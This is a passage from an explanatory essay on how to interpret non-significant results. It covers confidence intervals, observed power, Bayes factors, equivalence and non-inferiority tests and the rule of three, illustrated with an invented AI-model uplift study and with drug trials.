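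The RECOVERY trial of plasma from people who had recovered from COVID-19 had a much narrower interval. The ratio of the 28-day death rates in the two groups was 1.00, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.07. Hemming and colleagues still don't regard this as conclusive, citing a reanalysis that started from vague assumptions about the likely effect and put the probability of at least some benefit at 64%. But that probability includes benefits too small to notice, and the interval rules out changes much above 7%. A 7% reduction in deaths from a common disease would still be worth having, so it would be a little too strong to say that plasma has no meaningful benefit.

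Many back-pain trials resemble the third invented study. *Rehabilitation interventions in randomized controlled trials for low back pain* reports that 16 of 42 trials found effects too small to matter to patients and did not discuss this. Its subtitle states that statistical significance "often is not relevant".

An interval can also lie mostly on one side of zero without excluding it. In the RIGHT-2 trial, ambulance crews gave 1,149 people with a suspected stroke a drug that widens blood vessels or a sham treatment. The odds of a poor outcome were 25% higher with the drug, with an interval from 3% lower to 60% higher and a p-value of 0.08. Reporting only "no significant difference" would have hidden that nearly all the effects compatible with the data were harmful. Hemming and colleagues praise the investigators for describing the interval in words, as anything from a trivial benefit to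 a serious hazard, and for asking for more trials.

Percentages like these are hard to judge without the underlying risks. A 25% increase means 1 more bad outcome per 100 people if the underlying risk is 4 in 100, but 10 more if it is 40 in 100. Hemming and colleagues found that 13 of 28 trials with a yes-or-no outcome reported only the relative effect in their abstracts.

### How often researchers misread the result

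Hemming and colleagues collected 50 randomized trials that had appeared from 2017 onwards in four leading medical journals, and whose primary outcome was non-significant. These were not tiny studies; the median trial had 694 participants. Two of the reviewers independently classified the conclusion of each abstract:

- 28 stated or implied that there was no difference between the treatments.
- 19 reported only that the difference was not significant.
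- 2 preferred one of the treatments.
- 1 acknowledged that the result was inconclusive.

Of the 50 abstracts, 48 reported a confidence interval, so ignorance of confidence intervals does not explain this. The investigators still based their conclusions on the p-value. Hemming and colleagues suspect that everyone involved wants a definite answer. They also think some editors insist on the language of significance because they fear spin, in which authors exaggerate a result that narrowly missed the cut-off.

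The figure of 28 probably overstates the number of wrong conclusions. The reviewers did not check whether each interval excluded the effects that would matter, so some of the 28 trials may have shown that any difference was negligible. Still, only four of the 50 abstracts offered that kind of justification.

The problem occurs in psychology as well as medicine. Murphy and colleagues found the error in most of the psychology articles they read. They also summarise three earlier surveys of psychology journals, which reported rates of 38% for a sample of articles from 1940 to 1999, 63% for 2002 to 2004 and 72% for abstracts from 2015. These figures don't establish that standards declined, because the surveys used different journals and different rules for what counted as a mistake. When Murphy and colleagues compared 2009, 2015 and 2021 by a single set of rules, they found no significant differences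 between years, which does not show that the rate stayed the same.

Researchers who study animal minds make this error even in their titles. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined 283 articles, 44 of which had titles based on a non-significant result. In 37 of those titles, the authors claimed that there was no effect.

In 2019 Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane argued in *Nature* that this fallacy was a good reason to retire the concept of statistical significance. *Statistical significance and its critics* replies that researchers should keep the test and explain the fallacy, since the theory of testing already shows what is wrong with it. The theory does show this, but statisticians have been explaining the fallacy for decades, and the surveys suggest that explanation alone doesn't work very well.

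Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) made the most recent complaint in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August. They recommend equivalence tests and provide an online calculator for them. In announcing the paper, the University of Oxford claimed that the misreading occurs in about 50% of research papers and conference presentations. The university attributed that figure to unnamed "sources", so it should not count as another survey result.

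### Calculating power from the result

Many people who learn about power try to use it to interpret a non-significant result. The most common way is to assume that the true effect equals the observed one and calculate the power the study would then have had. Some statistical software prints this "observed power" automatically. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) listed 19 journals with articles that recommended calculating power after an experiment, and two of the journals had a policy of asking authors for it.

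Observed power is only the p-value in another form. For a one-sided test like the invented team's, with an observed lead of z standard errors:

observed power = Φ(z − 1.645)

The p-value depends only on z, so each p-value corresponds to exactly one observed power. The team's lead of 1.24 standard errors gives a p-value of 0.11 and an observed power of 34%. Any other study that used this test and got the same p-value would have the same observed power, whether it had 50 participants or 50,000. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives 50%, and every non-significant result gives less. So when a team reports a non-significant result, adding that the observed power was low gives no new information.

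Reasoning from observed power can also lead to the wrong conclusion. People who use it usually argue that if power was high and the test still failed to reject the null hypothesis, the null hypothesis is probably true or nearly so. A study of the same size as the team's, but with a lead of only 0.1 points, would have a p-value of 0.43 and an observed power of 7%. By this argument, the team's lead of 0.7 points supports "no effect" more strongly because its observed power is higher, even though it is further from zero. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

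A method that looks more sensible is to calculate power for an effect that would matter, rather than for the observed effect. Moher and colleagues recommended this for negative trials whose investigators had not calculated power beforehand. The method is not circular, and it describes what the study was capable of detecting. Hoenig and Heisey still object to using it to interpret the result, and their argument, which comes partly from the statistician Donald Schuirmann, is a good one.

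Suppose a team concludes that uplift is below 1 point whenever a result is non-significant and the study had at least 90% power to detect a 1-point uplift. A study with 69 people per group has that power. If it finds a non-significant lead of 0.5 points, the team concludes that uplift is below 1 point. But the study's 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.2, so an uplift of 1 point fits the data quite well. A study with 2,500 people per group and an interval of 0.04 to 0.26 excludes 1 point by a wide margin, but the team can't conclude that uplift is below 1 point because the result is significant. Under this rule, a more precise study has to produce an estimate closer to zero before the team can conclude that the effect is small, which is backwards.

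The confidence interval avoids this problem because it takes account of the result as well as the sample size. Freiman and colleagues calculated both power and 90% confidence intervals for their 71 trials. Judged by power alone, 67 trials could have missed a 25% improvement and 50 could have missed a 50% improvement. Judged by the intervals, a 25% improvement was still possible in 57 trials and a 50% improvement in 34. Some of the small trials had therefore ruled out a large benefit, because their results happened to point away from one. The interval-based counts are still very bad, but they are the better guide to what the trials had left open.

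Some people think the criticism of after-the-fact power has gone too far, but their objections don't justify using a test's observed power to interpret its own non-significant result. *Replication Index's The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey (2016)*, a blog post, agrees that the observed power of a single test is often uninformative, but complains that researchers cite Hoenig and Heisey as if every use of observed effect sizes were a fallacy. A later post on that blog, *Replication Index's The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations (2026)*, objects that people treat power calculations made in advance as always desirable and those made afterwards as always suspect. This is fair, since a calculation made in advance can rest on a very poor guess about the effect. Hoenig and Heisey also allowed a limited use for power in data analysis, such as checking whether several experiments were alike except in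 size.

### Blaming the sample size

Researchers can also use the fact that small studies can miss real effects as an excuse. In *Heed the data when results are not significant*, Hewitt, Mitchell and Torgerson (2008) warn that researchers who find no significant difference may blame a lack of power when the treatment doesn't work, calling the result "borderline" or the sample too modest for firm conclusions. Hewitt and colleagues regard this as a bias in interpretation, just as it is a bias to make too much of a non-significant result in the other direction.

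People who hoped for an effect, or were already sure there was one, are the most tempted to dismiss a nonsignificant result by saying the study was too small. Someone convinced that an AI model is dangerous could dismiss every study that finds no significant uplift this way, and then no such study would ever count against that belief.

The interval is a better guide than the sample size to whether a study was too small to rule out effects that matter. The 50-person study can fairly be called too small, because its interval reaches 1.8 points, but the 5,000-person study can't, because its interval is −0.09 to 0.13. Even a study of moderate size can be large enough. Suppose a team with 69 people per group finds that those with the model score 0.3 points lower than those without it, with an interval of about −1.0 to 0.4. If the team cares about uplifts of half a point or more, it has good evidence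 against them, even though its power to detect half a point was only 43%.

Anyone who calls a study underpowered should also say what size of effect it was unlikely to detect. Every study has low power to detect a small enough effect, so without that number the criticism applies to all of them.

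## When finding nothing is evidence that nothing is there

A search that finds nothing usually makes it less probable that the thing is there, and how much less depends on how good the search was. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false if taken literally. People often quote it when they warn against misreading non-significant results, and Altman and Bland used it as the title of their note.

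Suppose a woman has lost her passport and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is in her desk. She searches the drawers quickly, in a way that would find the passport 80% of the time if it were there, and finds nothing. In 100 situations like this, the passport would be in the desk 60 times, and she would miss it in 12 of them. It would be somewhere else the other 40 times, and she would find nothing in all 40. So she would find nothing 52 times, and the passport would be in the desk in 12 of those, which means her failed search has lowered the probability from 60% to 23%. If she had found nothing in a careful search that would find the passport 98% of the time, the probability would have fallen to 3%. After a glance that would find it 10% of the time, it would have fallen only to 57%.

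Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds after the search = odds before the search × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. Finding nothing is certain if the passport is elsewhere and has a 20% probability if it is in the desk, so the ratio is 1/0.2 = 5. Multiplying the odds that it is elsewhere by 5 raises them from 40:60 to 200:60, a probability of 77%.

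The direction of the change doesn't depend on these numbers. Econlib, an economics website, quotes a short proof by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before a search, the probability that something is there is a weighted average of the probability after a success and the probability after a failure. If a success would raise the probability, a failure must lower it, because the average has to equal the starting probability.

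In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Elliott Sober concluded that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can't be literally true. He suggested reading it charitably to mean that absence of evidence is typically not very much evidence of absence. In one of his examples, if two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms must once have lived, but very few animals leave a fossil that anyone finds. If the chance of having found an intermediate by now were 1%, the lack of one would be only 1/0.99, or about 1.01, times as probable without a shared ancestor as with one, which makes it very weak evidence against shared ancestry.

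Sober also uses the astronomer Arthur Eddington's example of someone who fishes with a wide-meshed net and catches no small fish. The net would have caught none whether or not the lake contained any, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the catch is no evidence about small fish. An uplift study has the same defect if its task is so easy that everyone gets full marks.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence of evidence counts only when researchers strongly expected to find something. Scientists who study the distant past seldom have such expectations, yet they still appeal to missing evidence. Brewer thinks they are justified because these appeals give them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. This may describe the practice fairly, but it doesn't conflict with Bayes' theorem, under which a failed search is evidence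 of absence if the search was more likely to fail with the thing absent than with it present. How strongly researchers expected to find something affects how much the failure counts.

### The word "non-significant" on its own

A significance test can be treated as a search for an effect. Suppose a reader learns only that a test at the 5% level was non-significant. If there is no effect, this happens 95% of the time. If there is an effect of a stated size, it happens whenever the test misses it, which has a probability of one minus the power. The likelihood ratio for no effect over that effect is therefore:

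0.95 / (1 − power)

In a test at the 5% significance level with 90% power, a nonsignificant result is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 times as likely if there is no effect as if there is an effect of the size used to calculate the power. A reader who began with even odds between these two hypotheses should now give no effect a probability of about 90%. At 35% power the ratio is 0.95/0.65, or about 1.5, and that probability rises to only 59%.

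The probability a reader starts with also matters. A reader who initially put the probability of no effect at only 10% would raise it to about 51% after the non-significant result with 90% power. In Cohen's screening example, the odds against schizophrenia were already 49 to 1 before the test.

These probabilities apply only if the effect must be either zero or the stated size. If other sizes are also possible, the 90% is not the probability that the effect is zero.

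### Using the observed difference

The invented team with 25 people per group had about 55% power to detect a true uplift of 1 point. Its non-significant result, taken alone, is about 2.1 times (0.95/0.45) as probable if the true uplift is zero as if it is 1 point. But the team also observed a lead of 0.7 points, which is closer to 1 than to 0.

For normally distributed averages, the likelihood ratio for a true effect δ over zero, given an observed difference d, is:

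exp[(δd − δ²/2) / standard error²]

With δ = 1, d = 0.7 and a squared standard error of 0.32, this is exp(0.2/0.32), or about 1.9. The data are nearly twice as probable if the model adds 1 point as if it does nothing. Someone who gave the two hypotheses even odds beforehand should now give the 1-point uplift a 65% probability, even though the test did not reject zero.

The two calculations give different answers because "non-significant" covers a lead of 0.7 points as well as a lead of zero or a deficit of 2 points. Most non-significant results favour zero over 1 point, but any lead above 0.5 favours 1 point over zero. A lead has to reach 0.93 to be significant, so leads between 0.5 and 0.93, including this one, are non-significant but still favour the effect.

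More power doesn't entirely remove this overlap. Greenland (2012), in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*, showed that it can occur even with 90% power. With 69 people per group, the team would have 90% power to detect a 1-point uplift, but leads between 0.5 and 0.56 would be non-significant and still favour the uplift, by up to 1.7 to 1. For a two-sided test with 90% power, the ratio can reach 3 to 1.

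Dienes and Mclatchie (2017) point out in *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing* that a non-significant result from even a low-powered study may be substantial evidence for the null hypothesis. The 50-person study had 55% power. If the group with the model had scored 0.7 points lower than the other group, that result would have been about 43 times as probable with a true uplift of zero as with one of 1 point.

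### Bayes factors

So far the alternative has been a single number, but people who think a model helps rarely have one in mind and think it might add half a point, or 1, or 2. A Bayes factor handles this by averaging the probability of the data over the possible effects, with stated weights, and comparing that average with the probability of the data under the null hypothesis.

Suppose the alternative is that the model adds either 1 point or 2, with equal weight. The observed lead of 0.7 is 1.87 times as probable under 1 point as under zero, but only 0.15 times as probable under 2 points. The average is 1.01, so the data favour neither zero nor this alternative, because the poor fit of 2 points offsets the better fit of 1 point.

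Harold Jeffreys developed tests based on Bayes factors from 1935 onwards. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021) explain in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that a Bayes factor provides evidence of absence when it strongly favours the null hypothesis, but shows only an absence of evidence when it is close to 1. A non-significant result doesn't distinguish between these two situations. In 2009, Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues proposed a standard version for comparing averages, with a default set of weights, which widely used statistical software now includes.

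The weights matter a great deal. A common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero, whose standard deviation, or spread, represents how large effects typically are if there are any. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, gives a formula for this case. Applied to the lead of 0.7 points in the 50-person study, it gives:

| Assumed spread of effects (points) | Bayes factor for zero | Probability of zero, from even odds |
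|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 89% |

The last row appears to be fairly good evidence that the model does nothing because it assumes an unrealistically wide spread of effects. A spread of 10 points is five times the standard deviation of individual scores, and hardly any treatment has effects that large. Most of the weight in that alternative is on effects that the data rule out, so the comparison favors zero mainly because the alternative fits the data so poorly.

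These alternatives also allow for a model that lowers scores. If the team considered only positive effects, with the same spread of 1 point, the Bayes factor would favour an effect by about 1.5 to 1 instead of favouring zero by 1.1 to 1. Readers will therefore find a Bayes factor almost impossible to interpret unless they know which alternative it used.

### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

A result can be statistically significant and still favour the null hypothesis. This is called the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. In 1957, the statistician Dennis Lindley showed that a result could be significant at the 5% level while the null hypothesis had a probability of 95%, even if its probability before the study had been quite small. Wagenmakers and Ly think he gave Jeffreys too little credit, because Jeffreys had been writing about the conflict since 1935.

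The table below uses the invented team's task and assumes a spread of 1 point. The second and third columns are for a lead that is barely significant in a two-sided test, and the last column is for an exact tie.

| People per group | Lead with two-sided p = 0.05 (points) | Bayes factor at that lead | Bayes factor for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.1 | 2.1 for an effect | 2.0 for zero |
| 2,500 | 0.11 | 2.6 for zero | 18 for zero |
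| 250,000 | 0.011 | 26 for zero | 177 for zero |

The p-value is the same in every row, but the Bayes factor changes from weak evidence for an effect to strong evidence for zero. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, gives an approximation that makes the reason clear. When the spread of effects τ is much larger than the standard error, and the observed difference is z standard errors from zero:

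Bayes factor for zero ≈ (τ / standard error) × exp(−z²/2)

Unlike the p-value, the Bayes factor also depends on the ratio in front, which grows as the study gets larger and the standard error shrinks. In the last row, a lead of 0.011 points would be unusual if the model did nothing, but much more unusual if its effect were drawn from a range of sizes around 1 point, because nearly all of those effects would have produced a far larger lead.

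The ratio also explains the spread problem in the previous table. Lindley had left the width of his alternative hypothesis out of the calculation. Maurice Bartlett corrected him the same year and noted that including it made the probability of the null hypothesis much more arbitrary.

Cousins reports that statisticians have not agreed on how to resolve the paradox, or even on whether it matters. He thinks it matters in particle physics, where researchers often have good reason to believe that a null hypothesis is true to far greater precision than they can measure. An effect of exactly zero is less plausible for an AI model, but Wagenmakers and Ly show that the paradox also arises when the sceptic expects small effects and the proponent expects larger ones, which is a realistic disagreement about uplift. The confidence interval in the last row of the table runs from about 0 to 0.022 points,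 so the true uplift on this task is clearly tiny, though whether it is exactly zero may remain in dispute.

The last column shows that evidence for a true null hypothesis builds up slowly. A hundred times as many people give only about ten times the evidence, even when the groups tie. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) notes that this happens with any alternative that puts some weight on effects very close to zero. The evidence builds up faster if the alternative gives almost no weight to such effects. This makes sense, since no feasible study can tell them apart from zero.

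Even so, a non-significant result can be good evidence for a value of zero rather than such an alternative. For the 5,000-person study with a lead of 0.02 points, the Bayes factor is about 17 to 1 in favour of zero when the assumed spread is 1 point.

### Non-significant trials in medicine

In *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results* (2023), Thomas Perneger and Angèle Gayet-Ageron calculated likelihood ratios for 169 non-significant primary results from 130 randomized trials published in six leading medical journals in 2021. For each result, they compared the hypothesis of no effect with the hypothesis of the effect that the trial's investigators had assumed when they chose their sample size.

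The median likelihood ratio was about 116 in favour of no effect, and 52% of the results had ratios above 100. A ratio of 100 would raise the probability of no effect to 92% even for someone who started at 10%. Fifteen results (9%) favoured the treatment. The p-values were a poor guide to the likelihood ratios, and the correlation between the two was only 0.16.

The result that most favoured a treatment came from a trial of surgery before birth for a defect of the diaphragm. Babies whose mothers had the surgery were 1.27 times as likely to survive to discharge from intensive care, with a confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.63. The trial was designed to detect a ratio of 1.36. The data were five times as probable under that ratio as under no effect, but the result was not statistically significant because the confidence interval included 1.

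Perneger and Gayet-Ageron go too far in concluding that many non-significant trials provide conclusive evidence of a lack of effect. Their likelihood ratios compare no effect with one particular effect, which was often optimistic. They acknowledge that when it is optimistic, a moderately favourable result will seem to support the hypothesis of no effect.

Two trials show how much the planned effect size can matter. A trial of celecoxib for colon cancer found a hazard ratio of 0.89, meaning that the rate of deaths and recurrences was 11% lower with the drug. A heart-failure trial found a similar hazard ratio of 0.88. The cancer investigators had planned for a hazard ratio of 0.79, and their likelihood ratio was about 1, favouring neither hypothesis. The heart-failure investigators had planned for a larger effect, a hazard ratio of 0.70, and their likelihood ratio was 9.6 in favour of no effect.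 If they had also planned for 0.79, the same data would have favoured the treatment by about 1.3 to 1.

Researchers in other fields have found much less support for null hypotheses. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Evidence in Support of the Null Hypothesis*, Brydges and Bielak (2019) calculated Bayes factors for 195 non-significant tests in the psychology of ageing. Only 8% gave strong evidence for the null hypothesis. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* reanalysed 55 non-significant findings. Eleven favoured no effect by more than 3 to 1, two favoured an effect by that much, and the other 42 were inconclusive, though 26 of them leaned towards an effect.

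Part of the gap probably comes from the method. A Bayes factor usually gives some weight to small effects, which are hard to distinguish from zero, while the likelihood ratios in the medical study used a single large effect. Sample size probably explains much of the rest, since trials in leading medical journals tend to be big. Most of the uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were much smaller, so a typical non-significant result from one of them is probably inconclusive.

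### The objection that the analyst chooses the answer

Many scientists distrust these methods because the analyst chooses what to compare the null hypothesis with. Lovric proves that any significant result in a simple normal model favours an effect under some assumed spreads of effects and the null hypothesis under others. In one of his examples, a study of 5,000 people has a p-value of exactly 0.05, which analysts would all calculate even if they disagreed about what it meant. But the Bayes factor for the null hypothesis varies from 0.62 to 20.7 as the assumed spread goes from 0.05 to 2 standard deviations.

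The choice of spread can also be abused. A wide enough spread makes any set of data favour the null hypothesis, so an AI developer that wanted evidence of no uplift could get it by assuming that any uplift would be very large.

Perneger and Gayet-Ageron prefer likelihood ratios partly because these ratios don't depend on anyone's prior beliefs. Two readers can start with different odds and still agree on how much the data should change those odds. But someone still has to choose the alternative hypothesis, as the heart-failure trial shows.

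Data can support a null hypothesis only in comparison with a stated alternative. A p-value is calculated without one, which is also why a large p-value can't show whether the data favour no effect. Power calculations need a stated effect too. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, argues that Bayes factors often make the alternative easier to choose, because researchers can usually say roughly how large an effect their theory predicts, while power and confidence intervals require them to name the smallest effect that would be interesting. This argument is more persuasive for a psychological theory than for a safety test, where people need to decide the smallest uplift that matters.

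Analysts can reduce this problem by fixing the alternative before they see the data and reporting results for a range of reasonable alternatives. For spreads between half a point and 2 points, the 50-person study's Bayes factor stays between 0.95 and 1.8, so analysts who choose different spreads in that range should agree that the study settles very little. Over the same range, the Bayes factor for the 5,000-person study with a lead of 0.02 goes from about 8 to 33. The analysts would disagree about how strong that evidence is, but they would all find that it favours zero.

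## How to show that an effect is smaller than a stated size

A team testing an AI model for safety usually needs to know whether the model's uplift is too small to matter, not whether it is exactly zero. A significance test can show that the uplift is this small if the team reverses the usual hypotheses. Before seeing any data, the team chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least that large. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the team can conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin.

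Reversing the null hypothesis also changes what people conclude from a weak study. A small, noisy study will usually fail to reject whatever null hypothesis it tests. If that hypothesis is "no uplift", careless readers take the failure as evidence that there is no uplift. If it is "an uplift of at least 1 point", the team has to report that it has not ruled out an uplift that matters.

### Two one-sided tests

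An equivalence test shows that an effect lies within the margin in both directions. The standard version comes from research on whether two formulations of a drug are interchangeable. In the 1980s, many researchers called two formulations equivalent if a test found no significant difference between them and had an estimated power of at least 80%. Schuirmann calculated in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987) that the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence this way could reach 6% in a small study and nearly 12% in a larger one, although many users of the method thought the limit was 5%.

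Schuirmann, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommended the two one-sided tests procedure instead. With a margin of 1 point, the invented team would apply it to its 50-person study as follows:

1. Test the null hypothesis that the true difference is −1 point or lower. The observed lead of 0.7 is 1.7 points above −1, or 3.0 standard errors, so the p-value is 0.001 and the team rejects this hypothesis.
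2. Test the null hypothesis that the true difference is 1 point or higher. The lead is only 0.3 points below 1, or 0.53 standard errors, so the p-value is 0.30 and the team does not reject this one.
3. Declare equivalence only if both tests reject. The p-value for the whole procedure is therefore the larger of the two, 0.30.

The team has shown that the model does not lower scores by a point or more, but it has not ruled out an increase of that size.

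The team can get the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −1 and 1. Here it runs from −0.2 to 1.6, so the team cannot declare equivalence. The procedure uses a 90% interval because each end corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, because the true effect cannot be beyond both −1 and 1 at once. If the true effect is 1 point or more, the team wrongly declares equivalence only when the second test wrongly rejects.

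Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests* that an effect can be both statistically different from zero and equivalent to zero. In the large invented study with a lead of 0.15 points, for example, the 90% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.24, so the model almost certainly helps, but by much less than 1 point. With a margin of 0.2 points, the same study would not establish equivalence.

Lakens also gives the real example of a replication of an experiment that had reported much harsher moral judgments among people who saw organic food. In the replication, which had 184 participants, the average judgments on a 7-point scale were 5.25 without organic food and 5.22 with it. The replicators set their margin at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, which Lakens converts to 0.384 points. (The margin works out to about 0.43 from his own figures, which would make the test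 easier to pass.) The two p-values were 0.001 and 0.004, so the replication ruled out effects that large in either direction.

A study that is too imprecise cannot pass this test. With 25 people per group, the 90% interval extends about 0.93 points either side of the observed lead, so it can never fit inside a margin of 0.9. Schuirmann thought a test should work this way, and he criticized a rival procedure that could pass imprecise studies. That procedure's p-value was the difference between the two one-sided p-values, so a study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40, both far from significant, would get 0.04 and pass.

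### Generic drugs

Regulators require this kind of evidence for most generic drugs in tablet or capsule form. A manufacturer usually has to show that its product delivers the active ingredient into the blood about as quickly and as fully as the original. Volunteers typically take both products, in random order, with a gap between them. Researchers then compare the two products on the drug's peak concentration in the blood and on total exposure over time.

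The current international standard is *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024) from ICH, the council through which drug regulators coordinate their rules. For both measures, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average to the original's must lie between 80.00% and 125.00%. These limits are symmetric for ratios because 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8.

The whole interval has to fit within these limits, so the observed ratio usually has to be much closer to 100% than the limits are. People sometimes misread the limits as allowing a generic to deliver 20% less of the drug than the original. The table shows three invented trials.

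| Observed ratio | 90% interval | Significantly different from 100%? | Bioequivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 86% to 101% | No | Yes |
| 90% | 78% to 104% | No | No |
| 95% | 92% to 98% | Yes | Yes |

Under the method Schuirmann criticized, the third product would have failed because its trial was precise enough to detect a harmless difference. The second trial, like the first, found no significant difference, but it could not rule out a shortfall of more than 20%.

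### When only one direction matters

Someone worried that a model might help an attacker doesn't need to rule out that it might hinder one, so they can use a non-inferiority test, which keeps only the second of the two tests. The name comes from trials that aim to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than the margin. Researchers also use the test for side effects. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes "non-inferior safety" as showing that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount.

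For the invented team, everything depends on the upper end of the interval:

upper bound = 0.7 + 1.645 × 0.57 ≈ 1.6 points

This is above the margin of 1, so the team has not shown that the uplift is below 1 point. To pass with 25 people per group, it would have needed a lead below about 0.07. It can still say that it has ruled out uplifts above 1.6 points. (Drug regulators usually run non-inferiority tests at a stricter 2.5% level, which would raise the bound to 1.8, the top of the ordinary 95% interval.)

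The FDA used this reasoning for diabetes drugs after concerns that some of them might damage the heart. Under its *Diabetes Mellitus* guidance (2008), a company had to compare the rates of heart attacks, strokes and similar events with and without its drug. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8, so the data had to rule out an 80% increase in risk. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

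If a drug has no effect on these events and the groups are equal in size, a company needs about 122 events for a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8, and about 611 for the same chance of ruling out 1.3. The FDA also considered the estimated ratio itself, and said that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound were below 1.8.

In March 2020, the FDA replaced this guidance with a new draft. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, none of the trials companies ran under the old rules found an increase in heart attacks and related events. Some found a decrease, which led the FDA to approve two of the drugs for reducing cardiovascular deaths.

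### How many people it takes

To calculate the sample size for ruling out an effect, a team can use the same formula as for detecting one, with the margin in place of the true effect. If the true uplift is zero, the team needs about 69 people per group for a 90% chance of ruling out an uplift of 1 point, the same number it would need to detect one. An equivalence test needs somewhat more people, because it can fail in either direction.

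| Margin (points) | People per group, non-inferiority test | People per group, equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 275 | 350 |
| 0.2 | 1,700 | 2,200 |
| 0.1 | 6,900 | 8,700 |
| 0.01 | 690,000 | 870,000 |

These numbers apply when the model provides no uplift, which is the easiest case for the team. If the true uplift is half a point and the margin is 1, the uplift is only half a point below the margin, and the non-inferiority test needs 275 people per group instead of 69. If the true uplift is 0.9 points, the test needs 6,900 per group. A team that expects a small but harmless uplift should use that uplift to choose its sample size. Otherwise, its study will probably be too small to show that the uplift is below the margin.

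No study can establish "no effect at all", because the required sample grows without limit as the margin approaches zero, and no sample is large enough when the margin is exactly zero. At that margin, the equivalence test would need a confidence interval that fits inside a single point. The null hypothesis of the non-inferiority test would be that the uplift is zero or more, and if the true uplift is zero, the test would reject that hypothesis in only 5% of studies, however many people took part.

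### When nothing happens at all

Some studies count successes instead of averaging scores. Even when nobody succeeds, the result is consistent with a range of true success rates, as any other result is.

If each person has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all n people fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, the solution is roughly:

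upper bound ≈ 3/n

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in 1983. If none of 50 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6% (the exact figure is 5.8%). To lower that bound to 1%, a team would need about 300 people with no successes, and to lower it to 0.1%, about 3,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule for samples above 30 and urge surgeons to remember it when they read about operations with a complication rate of zero.

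Suppose the invented team had also counted how many people completed the whole task, and nobody in either group did. The observed completion rates would be identical and the p-value would be 1. But with only 25 people in the group with the model, the true completion rate with the model could be as high as 11%. If people without the model almost never complete the task, the uplift could be nearly that large. An 11% uplift would be a great deal for a task that only a few people in the world need to complete to cause serious harm.

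The upper bound is not an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a Bayesian critique of using it as one, argues that analysts who use a 95% upper bound to be cautious can make worse decisions when they feed it into later calculations. For example, if one procedure has no failures in 10 trials and another has none in 50, their bounds are 26% and about 6%. An analyst who ranked them by these bounds would prefer the second, even if there were good reasons to think the first was safer. The article recommends using everything already known about the event. That is good advice for a decision-maker, but in a new field there may be little to use, and a developer who thinks its model is harmless could easily choose a prior that reflects that belief. The 3/n bound shows what the data alone rule out.

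### Choosing a margin

An equivalence or non-inferiority result means little without its margin. Schuirmann held that experts in the subject, not the statistician, should set the margin. Lakens recommends that any abstract declaring an effect equivalent to zero also state the limits.

The best justification for a margin is the consequence of an effect that large. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives the example of streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug. Pooled trials had shown that it reduced deaths after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. When a company tested a newer drug, reteplase, against streptokinase, a placebo group would have been unethical. Reviewers instead took 2.1 points as a cautious estimate of streptokinase's benefit and decided that a new drug must preserve at least half of it, which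 set the margin at 1.05 points. The trial ruled out an increase in deaths that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

The second part of this argument rests on judgement rather than data. A margin of 1.05 points means accepting a new drug even when the data still allow for about one extra death per 100 patients. The EMA warns that preserving half the benefit does not justify a margin by itself, since losing half of a very large benefit could be unacceptable. It also expects the margin to be smaller than the difference investigators would use to plan an ordinary trial, because a difference worth looking for is too large to dismiss.

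Psychologists seldom have such clear consequences to work from. Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin should use the smallest effect they have the resources to study. With 100 people per group, for example, an equivalence test has 80% power for a margin of about 0.41 standard deviations. He acknowledges that passing such a test does not show that the effect is too small to matter.

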